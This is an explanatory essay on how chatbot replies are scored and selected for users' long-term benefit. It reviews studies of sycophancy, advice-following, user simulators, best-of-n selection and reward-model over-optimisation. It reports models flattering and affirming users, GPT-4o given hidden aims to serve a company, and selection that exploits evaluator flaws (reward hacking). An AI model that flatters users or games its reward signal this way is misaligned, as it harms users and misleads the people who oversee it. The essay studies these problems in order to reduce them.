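In one conversation, the simulated user was choosing between a stable job and a better one in a more expensive city. The tested model, GPT-5.6 Terra, first offered a way to weigh the two. When the user demanded a straight answer, it told them to turn the offer down, and it later admitted that it had sounded too certain. The researchers present this as a failure because the model made the decision for the user. That judgment doesn't establish whether a real person would have been happier in the other city.

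Nineteen outside experts checked a sample of the conversations. The evaluator agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement rises from chance toward perfect agreement, was 0.667. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, 83.3% is two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A majority verdict requires several experts to read the same conversation, which happened for only four metrics. With nine conversations per metric, the agreement rate is probably based on about 36 cases.

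On those four metrics, pairs of experts agreed between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, and least often on whether a model had helped a learner to work something out. An evaluator can hardly be accurate about a behaviour that experts define differently. The evaluator was also not fully consistent. When it assessed the same 240 conversations three times, all three verdicts matched for 90% of the conversations testing harmful behaviours and 75% of those testing beneficial ones. The greater consistency on harmful behaviours gives some support to the veto, which depends only on recognising those.

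Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they measure behavioural proxies, and that a model could pass a test of supporting users' agency without making anyone more autonomous. The MIT Media Lab is less careful on the website for the benchmark, ImpactBench. It criticizes most other benchmarks for testing models' abilities and ignoring their effects on users, but every user in ImpactBench was simulated.

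### Replies that people prefer

The rating a user gives at the time at least comes from a real person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*) how far that rating can diverge from the reply's other effects. They first found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test the effects of this endorsement.

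In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set up one version to affirm the user's actions and another not to. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. The affirming reply raised their sense of being right by 62% and 43%, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%.

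Participants nevertheless trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. An evaluator that accurately predicted these ratings would choose the affirming draft.

An evaluator might not catch the problem by looking for gushing language, because a warm, human-sounding style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. A better clue is whether the reply mentions the other person. In an exploratory analysis in the preprint, the affirming chatbot mentioned that person and their point of view significantly less often. A rubric could check for such mentions, though nobody has shown that adding them would change what users do next.

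These experiments measured intentions a few minutes after the reply, so they don't show whether anyone actually failed to apologise. A large online community had judged the person in the written dilemmas to be in the wrong, but there was no such judgment for the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The result shows that immediate ratings can diverge from an outcome the researchers had good reason to care about, but not that the less popular reply was better for every user.

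### Advice that people follow

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a longer follow-up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered questions about what they had done and how they felt.

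Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. More than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. But people don't follow such advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models over time, describes an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly.

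Following the advice did not make people better off than talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so the data are consistent with no effect. An evaluator trained on mood at the end of the chat would have learned to rate conversations about hobbies above conversations about the user's problem, but the later scores don't support that ranking.

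The trial's results would also have been misleading without a control group. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up, so an engineer with only the chat logs and survey answers might conclude that the advice had worked. But people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved by at least as much, at 0.17. Perhaps those who were ready to make changes both followed suggestions and felt better. Similarly, about 6% to 8% of participants had crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety by the follow-up, and the rate was much the same whichever conversation they had.

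Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and the later well-being score by 0.05 (interval 0.01 to 0.08). This was a small improvement over advice given without that information, and the personalised advice group still ended up no better off than the hobby group.

During the trial, an evaluator also screened GPT-4o's messages, and the system regenerated any it flagged. Luettgau and colleagues had trained this evaluator, a small model, on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors. It distinguished safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy in a test that excluded advice rated in the middle of the five-point scale, and it identified the exact level of harm 70% of the time. After the trial, the researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages to be potentially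 harmful. Professionals' ratings can therefore train a model to recognise advice they consider dangerous, but the trial doesn't show how the blocked messages would have affected users.

### A month of chatbot use

One conversation may be too little to change how someone feels weeks later. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

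These assignments had small effects that depended on the measure. After adjustment for time spent, people assigned to personal topics ended up lonelier than those who chose their own (0.03 on a four-point scale), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06 on a five-point scale). An evaluator that predicted loneliness and one that predicted dependence could therefore favor opposite kinds of conversation.

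People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of time, so someone whose month was going badly might have turned to the chatbot more often. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the small fall in loneliness across all participants could have been due to the season.

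People's loneliness at the start predicted their loneliness at the end far better than anything about the chatbot did. The regression coefficient for initial loneliness was 0.88, while those for the two voice modes and personal topics were no larger than 0.04. The researchers' joint summary with OpenAI, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), advises against generalising from the results because effects varied with the person and how they used the system. It adds that emotional use is concentrated in a small group and may not show up in averages. An evaluator trained to predict average outcomes could therefore miss the people for whom the choice of reply matters most.

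### Predicting a change of belief

These studies measured effects after they occurred. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models can predict such effects. Its 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. They then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the belief again. In four of the six conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either to benefit the user or to serve a company's interests.

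Four language models then read each transcript and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, clearly better than chance.

| Predicting model | Correlation without a user profile | Correlation with a user profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 0.430 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 |
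| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 |

The profiles, which contained demographic details and personality scores, clearly helped only DeepSeek. Other personal information could still be useful. For the worried user, knowing what happened the last time the subject came up would probably help more than knowing their age and how extraverted they are.

A correlation of 0.46 still leaves large errors. The changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so always guessing the average change would give a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 22. GPT-4o's error was 20.0, and the other three models' errors without profiles were between 21.3 and 21.9. All four models are now old, and newer ones may predict better, but they could not recover facts that the transcript does not contain.

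The test was also easier than an evaluator's task in one respect, because the models read the whole conversation, including the user's reactions to earlier replies. A user who writes "I hadn't thought of that" has already partly revealed the effect. An evaluator choosing among drafts must predict their effects before the user has reacted to any of them. The models also knew each person's starting point, which helps with prediction because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 has little room to move up.

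Shen and colleagues also tested nine existing measures of manipulation, deception and persuasiveness on the same conversations. Eight did not correlate significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. So an evaluator can recognise a tactic in the text without knowing how much it affected the reader.

Predictions were most accurate when GPT-4o used personal information in pursuit of a harmful aim (a correlation of up to 0.54) and least accurate when it used such information for the user's good (0.18 to 0.34). An evaluator that selects for benefit would mostly work with replies of the second kind. The test covered only predictions of beliefs minutes later, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted or benefited the users.

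### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

An evaluator that simulates the rest of the conversation depends on its user simulator. Most checks test whether the simulated user sounds real. For ImpactBench, ten members of the research team rated 86 conversations and judged 81.4% of them somewhat or very realistic. But predicting a reply's impact also requires the simulated user to make the decisions a real user would.

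Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TRACER* with 3,866 real customer-service conversations from a mobile app. A conversation counted as a success for the merchant if the customer left their contact details, and 51.24% of the real customers did. The researchers gave several language models a customer's profile and the merchant's opening message, and had them generate the rest of the conversation.

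| Simulator | Share who left contact details | Same outcome as the real customer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5.8% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 56.4% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 79.7% | 58.4% |
| TRACER-7B, trained on real conversations | 50.5% | 79.2% |

The general-purpose models were little better than chance at matching each customer's decision. One simulator almost never agreed, and another agreed far too readily. If an impact evaluator used them to simulate a conversation about whether to talk to a partner, the results might depend more on the choice of simulator than on the draft reply.

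TRACER, the researchers' own simulator, did much better after training on 8,040 real conversations. In the first stage of training, it learned to imitate customers' messages. It then sounded fairly human, and people shown one of its conversations beside a real one picked out the real one only 61.8% of the time, against over 98% for the general-purpose models. But only 12.2% of its simulated customers left their details. A second stage, which rewarded it for reaching the same outcome as the real conversation by a similar route, raised the share to about 50%. Learning to sound like a customer therefore wasn't enough to teach the simulator to decide like one, which needed a separate training signal.

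The simulator was also good at comparing whole systems. When TRACER and human role-players each tested seven assistants, the two rankings by success rate had a correlation of 0.955. Errors about individual customers can cancel out in an average over many conversations, but not when an evaluator chooses one draft for one user.

Customer service also has a clear outcome that the app records within the conversation. To train a comparable simulator for personal advice, a company would need thousands of conversations with known later outcomes. With those, it could train an evaluator directly.

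### Accuracy across conversations and accuracy between drafts

Most of these results come from comparing different people in different conversations, whereas a best-of-n evaluator compares drafts written for the same person. An evaluator can be good at telling people or conversations apart and still be useless for choosing between drafts.

Judging by the four-week study, an evaluator that looks only at how lonely a user seems would predict quite accurately how lonely they will be in a month. But it would give all sixteen drafts the same score, because they all answer the same user. Another evaluator might look poor across conversations and still rank the drafts for each message well, because raw reward-model scores are not comparable from one message to another.

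An evaluator that learns from past conversations can even rank replies in the wrong order. Suppose half of the users who ask about an evasive partner are mildly worried and half are badly worried. A chatbot reassures 80% of the mildly worried users and 20% of the badly worried ones, and asks the rest questions. The table gives the share of each group who are doing well a month later, again with invented figures.

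| | After reassurance | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly worried users | 80% | 85% |
| Badly worried users | 30% | 40% |
| All users | 70% | 49% |

Questions work better than reassurance for users with smaller problems and for those with larger ones. Yet in the combined data users do much better after reassurance, because it mostly went to people with smaller problems. To avoid being misled by this, an evaluator trained on these outcomes would need to recognise how worried each user was. If the message doesn't make that clear, the evaluator will learn to favour reassurance. Its predictions across conversations would be better than chance, but it would still pick reassurance over a question, which is the better draft.

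Random assignment solves this problem. For a sample of messages from users who have agreed to it, the system could send a randomly chosen acceptable draft and ask about the outcome later. Any difference in outcomes between users who received different kinds of draft would then be due to the drafts. Cheng and colleagues did something similar by randomly giving people an affirming or a non-affirming reply to the same written dilemma. An operator would have to use real messages and wait for later outcomes.

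### What a given accuracy is worth

Let ρ be the correlation, among the drafts for one message, between the evaluator's score and true benefit. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, a draft that scores one standard deviation above the mean has an expected true benefit ρ standard deviations above the mean. The best of sixteen drafts scores 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the expected gain from best-of-16 is

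ρ × 1.77 × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of true benefit among the drafts. The next table gives the gain in units of σ, along with how often the evaluator would rank two random drafts correctly.

| Correlation among drafts (ρ) | Pairs ranked correctly | Gain with 4 drafts | Gain with 16 drafts | Gain with 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
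| 0.1 | 53% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| −0.1 | 47% | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.25 |

With a correlation of 0.1, going from 16 drafts to 100 raises the expected result by only 0.07. Keeping 16 drafts but using an evaluator with a correlation of 0.4 raises it by 0.53. If the correlation is negative, each extra draft makes the expected result worse. The formula also assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest-scoring drafts as among the rest, which may not hold when selection favours drafts that the evaluator overrates.

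None of the studies described here measured ρ for the later benefit of personal advice. The belief-change correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 come from different people's conversations, so they don't belong in the formula. The nearest figure is the 67% accuracy of Nextdoor's subject-line evaluator, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5 under the normal model, but that evaluator predicted clicks averaged over hundreds of people.

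ρ is also easy to underestimate. True benefit here means the expected effect of a draft, but what actually happens to a user depends on many other things too. If the choice of draft explains 1% of the variation in later well-being, even a perfect evaluator's scores would correlate at only 0.1 with the outcomes users report. A weak correlation with reported outcomes therefore doesn't show that an evaluator is bad.

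The gain also depends on σ, which may be small for ordinary messages. In the British trial, giving the model personal information for the whole conversation raised later well-being by 0.05. Suppose the effects of the drafts for a single message have a standard deviation of 0.05 on the same scale. Best-of-16 would then raise well-being by about 0.035 with a correlation of 0.4, and by about 0.009 with a correlation of 0.1. If well-being scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 1, a trial would need roughly 12,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger gain, and about 200,000 for the smaller one. Adjusting for how people felt at the start could cut those numbers by up to three-quarters, to about 3,100 and 50,000.

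Some messages matter much more than average, such as one from a user deciding whether to stop a medication, and the draft replies to them could differ greatly in true benefit. An effect on a more specific outcome would also be easier to detect than an effect on general well-being. In the invented example of the worried user, where 60% settle the question after one draft and 45% after the other, about 170 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The designer would then have to be confident that settling the question is good for the people who ask.

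## What happens to true benefit when replies are selected for a high score

The formula ρ × 1.77 × σ for the gain from best-of-16 holds only if the evaluator is as reliable about its highest-scoring drafts, the only ones that best-of-n sends, as about the others. If its worst errors are near the top of its range, drawing more drafts can lead to over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. Researchers often cite Goodhart's law here, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

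### The winner's curse

The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that best-of-n has the same problem. The winning draft usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the evaluator overrated it.

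Suppose the drafts' true benefits have a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1, both normally distributed. The highest-scoring of sixteen drafts then scores 2.50 above the mean on average, but its true benefit is only 1.25 above the mean. With a noisier evaluator, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, the winner's average score rises to 3.95 above the mean, while its average true benefit falls to 0.79 above the mean.

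An operator who judges the system by its winning scores will therefore think it works better than it does. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) study evaluators that give the same draft different scores on different runs, as a prompted language model may. Scoring the winner again in a run not used for selection gives an unbiased estimate of the evaluator's average score for that draft. If the operator has only a table of K scores per draft, they can select using K−1 of them, check the winner on the remaining one, and repeat with each score held out in turn. Shah and Li prove that no estimate computed from the table alone is always unbiased for a system that selects on all K scores.

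Scoring a reply again corrects only the errors that change from run to run. A reward model that overrates flattery will overrate the same flattering reply every time.

### Random and systematic errors

In the calculation above, a fixed share of the winner's lead is real, and that share depends on how large the errors are compared with the true differences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives it as Var(benefit) / (Var(benefit) + Var(error)). Errors of this kind reduce the gain from selection but don't reverse it, so more drafts always help.

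Random errors do more damage if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal curve. Suppose an otherwise perfect evaluator gives a random 1% of drafts an enormous bonus, whose size varies from draft to draft. If a pool contains any of these drafts, one of them wins, and it is on average no better than an ordinary draft. The winner's expected benefit is 1.50 standard deviations above the mean with 16 drafts, 0.92 with 100 and 0.14 with 300. With more drafts it approaches the mean but doesn't fall below it, because the bonus is unrelated to benefit.

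Systematic errors follow some feature of the text, and selecting for a high score can then produce a reply worse than the average draft. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Selection then favors drafts longer than any the model was trained on, where the rule no longer holds. Similarly, an evaluator for personal advice might learn that good replies contain sympathetic phrases, and give its highest score to a draft that contains little else.

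*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) describes best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct replies and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. It shows that, when scores are normally distributed, incorrect replies can win despite a lower average score if their scores vary enough. Suppose good and bad replies are equally common, good replies' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and bad replies' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The evaluator ranks a random good reply above a random bad one 67% of the time. But half of the replies that score above 2 are bad, as are 75% of those above 3 and 94% of those above 4. Drawing more replies tends to raise the winning score, and at high scores most replies are bad.

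### A worked example

Let u be a draft's score rank among everything the generator might write for a message, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Suppose its true benefit is

u − 0.9u²⁰.

The second term is tiny for most drafts, so benefit rises with the score over most of the range. Benefit peaks at 0.82 around the 86th percentile, then falls to 0.63 at the 95th, 0.25 at the 99th and 0.10 at the very top. Above the median score, only the top 3% of all drafts have below-average benefit.

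Under best-of-n, the average of uᵏ is n/(n+k), so the average benefit is n/(n+1) − 0.9n/(n+20).

| Drafts (n) | Average score rank of the winner | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.16 |

True benefit is highest when the reply is chosen from five drafts. With 26 or more, the user would be better off with the generator's first draft. The evaluator is still excellent by the usual measures, since its score rank has a correlation of 0.89 with true benefit across all drafts. An operator who looked only at that correlation would expect choosing from sixteen drafts to benefit the user more than choosing from five.

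The effect of adding one more draft to n drafts depends on the slope of the benefit curve, averaged with weight uⁿ(1−u), where u is the score percentile. That weight is greatest at u = n/(n+1). This is around the 83rd percentile for 5 drafts, where the curve is still rising, and around the 98th for 64 drafts, where it is falling steeply. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses this reasoning to prove that, if benefit rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, the average benefit under best-of-n has a single peak, so once one more draft stops helping, no later draft will help either.

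### Gao and colleagues' gold-standard evaluator

Measuring this curve with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. This model, which they called the gold reward model, labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then used a small evaluator to select replies and checked those replies with the gold model.

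The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the replies sent and the generator's own. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in gold score and α and β are constants that depend on the evaluator. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

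In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 2 nats, or about 19 drafts, selection would become worse than no selection only beyond 8 nats, or about 8,100 drafts. This decline is much slower than in the worked example, where the same fall takes 26 drafts.

Larger evaluators did better. With the generator's size and the amount of data held constant, α and β changed smoothly as the evaluator grew, and β, which causes the decline, got smaller. Gao and colleagues attribute most of that decline to systematic errors on unfamiliar replies, and think the improvement shows that larger evaluators are more robust. More training data also helped, but evaluators of every size remained close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

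A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its replies were better to begin with. Its gold score still peaked at nearly the same divergence and then fell.

Reinforcement learning did not prevent over-optimisation either, which matters for the proposal to train good conduct into the model. It needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and more to over-optimise. Gao and colleagues found the two methods fairly similar at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

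These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old. A more lasting limit is that the gold model was itself trained on labellers' preferences, so the experiment measures the gap between a small model of approval and a large one. It does not measure the additional gap between approval and what is good for someone a month later. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out mismatches between the labels and what people really want.

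### One turning point or several

Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that over-optimisation has a predictable shape. Their theorem states that, as n rises, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once, for any true reward that is bounded. That gives four regimes, which depend on whether true reward rises or falls with the score at the bottom and at the top of the range:

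| Regime | Among the lowest-scoring replies | Among the highest-scoring replies | Effect of raising n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Always helps |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Helps, then harms |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Harms, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Always harms |

The theorem is too general as stated. Adding 0.9u¹⁰⁰⁰ to the benefit in the worked example makes the very best-scoring drafts excellent again and meets all of its conditions. The average benefit is then 0.66 with 5 drafts, 0.32 with 128 and 0.57 with 1,000, so it turns twice. The table would class this curve as monotonic improvement. A single turning point is guaranteed only if benefit itself turns no more than once as the score rises, which is close to the condition in *Whether or Where?*

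That paper also notes that averaging over different prompts can produce several turning points, for instance if benefit peaks at a low n for easy prompts and a high n for hard ones. A chatbot receives such a mixture of prompts. The best n may be quite different for recipe requests and requests for reassurance, so a single setting could be wrong for both.

In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a small generator with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model trained on human preferences. They trained evaluators with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels deliberately flipped. They selected from 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was worse with flipped labels and with less training data. In some runs the true reward fell from the start, so it was best not to select at all. In others it fell or stayed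 flat and then rose at large n. An operator therefore can't assume that an evaluator will help even at small n.

### Tests on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-standard design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained evaluators from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of that model's comparisons. For each evaluator, they looked for the n that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 replies per prompt.

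The peak gain grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the gain that is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where K is the KL divergence. Selecting harder helps only until K reaches about log M, and after that the evaluator hasn't learned enough to justify it. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √log M, then going from 10,000 labels to a million would raise it by only 22%. The largest useful n would grow much faster, roughly in line with the number of labels relevant to a given message.

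For the smallest evaluator, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained only 57.1%. The slow growth is therefore better established than the exact formula, and it persisted when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

If a service trains its evaluator on follow-up surveys and collects 10,000 answers from a million conversations, having ten times as many conversations would therefore help little. Collecting labels in rounds may help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that, in reinforcement learning, retraining the evaluator on fresh labels k times adds β·d·log k to the final gold score, because each new evaluator is trained on the kind of reply that the previous one scored highly. But if labels take a month to arrive, six rounds would take half a year.

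*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 evaluators. For most questions, the evaluator had to find the one good reply among four, so guessing would score 25%. The best evaluator averaged 84.1 out of 100, but scored only 66.3 on judging whether a reply followed precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. Evaluators' scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with their performance in best-of-n selection on other tasks.

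The benchmark is a good way to choose between evaluators. It is less useful for deciding how strongly to select with the chosen evaluator, because a test with four replies rarely includes one in the top 1% of scores. The evaluator in the worked example would do well on such a test, since best-of-4 gives a benefit of 0.65, which is close to its maximum. The benchmark's questions also mostly have answers that someone can check immediately, unlike advice about an evasive partner.

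### Drawing fewer drafts

The simplest remedy is to keep n, the number of candidate replies, below the point where true benefit peaks, though choosing n is difficult. Sriraman and Block found that no other selection method beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n, at least by win rate, so this is more than a temporary fix.

When true reward is available immediately, the search takes little compute. OpenAI describes a method that needs only one pool of drafts per test message. The operator obtains both scores for every draft and finds which draft would win in every possible subset of size n. With four drafts and n = 2, for example, the highest-scoring draft wins three of the six pairs, the next wins two and the third wins one. Weighting each draft's true reward by its share of wins and adding the results gives the expected true reward for that n. The same pool works for every n up to the number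 of drafts it contains.

The method does not work for later benefit because it needs the true benefit of every draft in the pool, and the user receives only one. An operator could instead send random drafts to consenting users, follow up with them, and use their answers to estimate the result of best-of-n. It would weight each answer by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the draft's score rank on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), so that each draft counts in proportion to how often best-of-n would send it.

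Most answers then have almost no weight in the estimate. For best-of-16, 10,000 answers give only as much precision as about 1,200 equally weighted ones, and for best-of-64, about 310. If well-being varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for best-of-16 is about 0.06. Under the earlier assumptions for an evaluator with a correlation of 0.4, the gain the operator is looking for may be only 0.035. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 330,000 answers, or 33 million conversations if 1% of them yield an answer.

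Few services could do that, so most would have to choose a small n out of caution. With a good evaluator, going from 16 drafts to 4 loses about two-fifths of the gain. This loss is modest if the alternative is an unknown risk of harm, and writing fewer drafts also saves time and computing.

### Soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n makes a high score less decisive by picking each draft with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If the score is the rank u and λ is 6, the top draft is about 20 times as likely to be picked as the median one.

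In one of Khalaf and colleagues' tests, the generator wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and the researchers reversed the top of the evaluator's ranking. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ did about 10% better than plain best-of-n with about 50 or more drafts. With their trained evaluators, soft best-of-n reached the peak true reward and then stayed roughly level as n rose.

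Soft best-of-n is inefficient because the system still has to write and score every draft, but deliberately leaves much of the information in the scores unused. In the worked example, it reaches a benefit of at most 0.63 with a very large pool, slightly less than plain best-of-5.

Khalaf and colleagues introduce Best-of-Poisson, which randomises the number of drafts instead. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs plain best-of-n with that many drafts. The appeal is mostly mathematical. With only one setting to tune, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the distribution of replies that stays closest to the generator for a given expected proxy score. But a distribution that is optimal for the proxy score need not be good for users, and a random number of drafts makes the waiting time less predictable.

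HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for choosing n, λ or μ. It takes a set of replies with both proxy scores and true rewards, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and searches for the setting at which a small increase no longer changes the average true reward. In the worked example, it gives n = 4.86 for plain best-of-n, which rounds to 5. The algorithm assumes a single turning point, so it could stop at the wrong one if there are several.

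The tuning also needs samples of true reward. Khalaf and colleagues suggest substituting a stronger reward model or a language model when these are unavailable. That would prevent the system from exploiting quirks specific to the weaker evaluator, but both evaluators may well give high scores to agreeable replies, and then the tuning would not correct that bias. Tuning on follow-up surveys would face the same shortage of answers as choosing n.

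Another approach adds random noise to the scores before selecting. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) uses the noise mainly to protect the people whose preferences trained the evaluator. The noise also keeps the amount by which the evaluator overrates the winner, on average, within a fixed limit, however many drafts the system draws. However, the win rate on the evaluator's own scores then levels off below 100%, at 76% if the noise is as large as the spread of the evaluator's errors.

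### Pessimism about unusual replies

An evaluator is least reliable on replies unlike those it was trained on, and a large pool is more likely to contain such replies. A 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n selection can perform badly for this reason when n, the number of drafts, is large. According to *Privacy Without Regret*, they showed that the shortfall from the best achievable reward can grow with ε√n, where ε is the typical size of the evaluator's errors. Quadrupling the number of drafts can therefore double the shortfall.

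Their remedy is the weighted lottery that Wachi and colleagues later combined with a safety filter. The lottery never picks a draft that scores below a cut-off, and it limits how much a high score can raise a draft's chances of being picked.

The table shows the result of applying each method to the worked example, with the method's setting chosen to suit the curve. The last column shows the result with the same setting if the evaluator were always right, so that true benefit equaled u.

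| Method | Setting | Benefit in the worked example | Benefit if the evaluator were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-n | 5 drafts | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Plain best-of-n | 64 drafts | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Soft best-of-n | λ = 6, very large pool | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 6 drafts on average | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Pessimistic lottery | Nothing below the 55th percentile, very large pool | 0.68 | 0.85 |

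The lottery does best here because it rules out the poorer half of the drafts without favouring the very top. However, the cautious methods differ little, and all of them do about 0.14 worse than best-of-64 if the evaluator is sound. Whether their protection against an unsound evaluator justifies that loss depends on the shape of the curve, which the operator doesn't know.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to individual replies. Some learning algorithms give an agent a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. This method reverses the idea by lowering the scores of atypical replies, without retraining the reward model. It needs no outcome data to recognise an unusual reply, which is an advantage when outcomes take weeks. However, setting the size of the penalty still requires some measure of true benefit.

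This kind of pessimism penalizes unusual replies, but the worry about chatbots is mostly about ordinary ones. If fourteen of sixteen drafts for the worried user are comforting, a comforting reply is typical, so the penalty doesn't apply even when the evaluator overrates comfort. The well-judged questioning reply, which makes up 3% of drafts, might look atypical and lose points.

### Combining several evaluators

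*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses several reward models instead of one. The system can average their scores or use the lowest score each draft receives, so that a draft is selected only if no model gives it a low score.

Averaging several evaluators' scores reduces the errors that the evaluators don't share. The noisy evaluator from the start of this section, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, gives a real gain of 0.79 with sixteen drafts when used alone. Averaging four such evaluators with independent errors raises the gain to 1.25. The gain is only 0.94 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and it stays at 0.79 if their errors are identical. Shah and Li show that averaging can occasionally make the choice worse, even with independent errors. In their example, one draft is worth 0.5 and the other nothing, and each score is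 exactly 1 too high or 1 too low. Choosing on a single score gives an average value of 0.375, while choosing on the mean of two scores gives 0.344.

Taking the lowest of the evaluators' scores also helps against systematic errors, but again only if the evaluators err on different drafts. Four reward models trained on the same thumbs-up ratings will probably all overrate flattery. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Khalaf and colleagues cite, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

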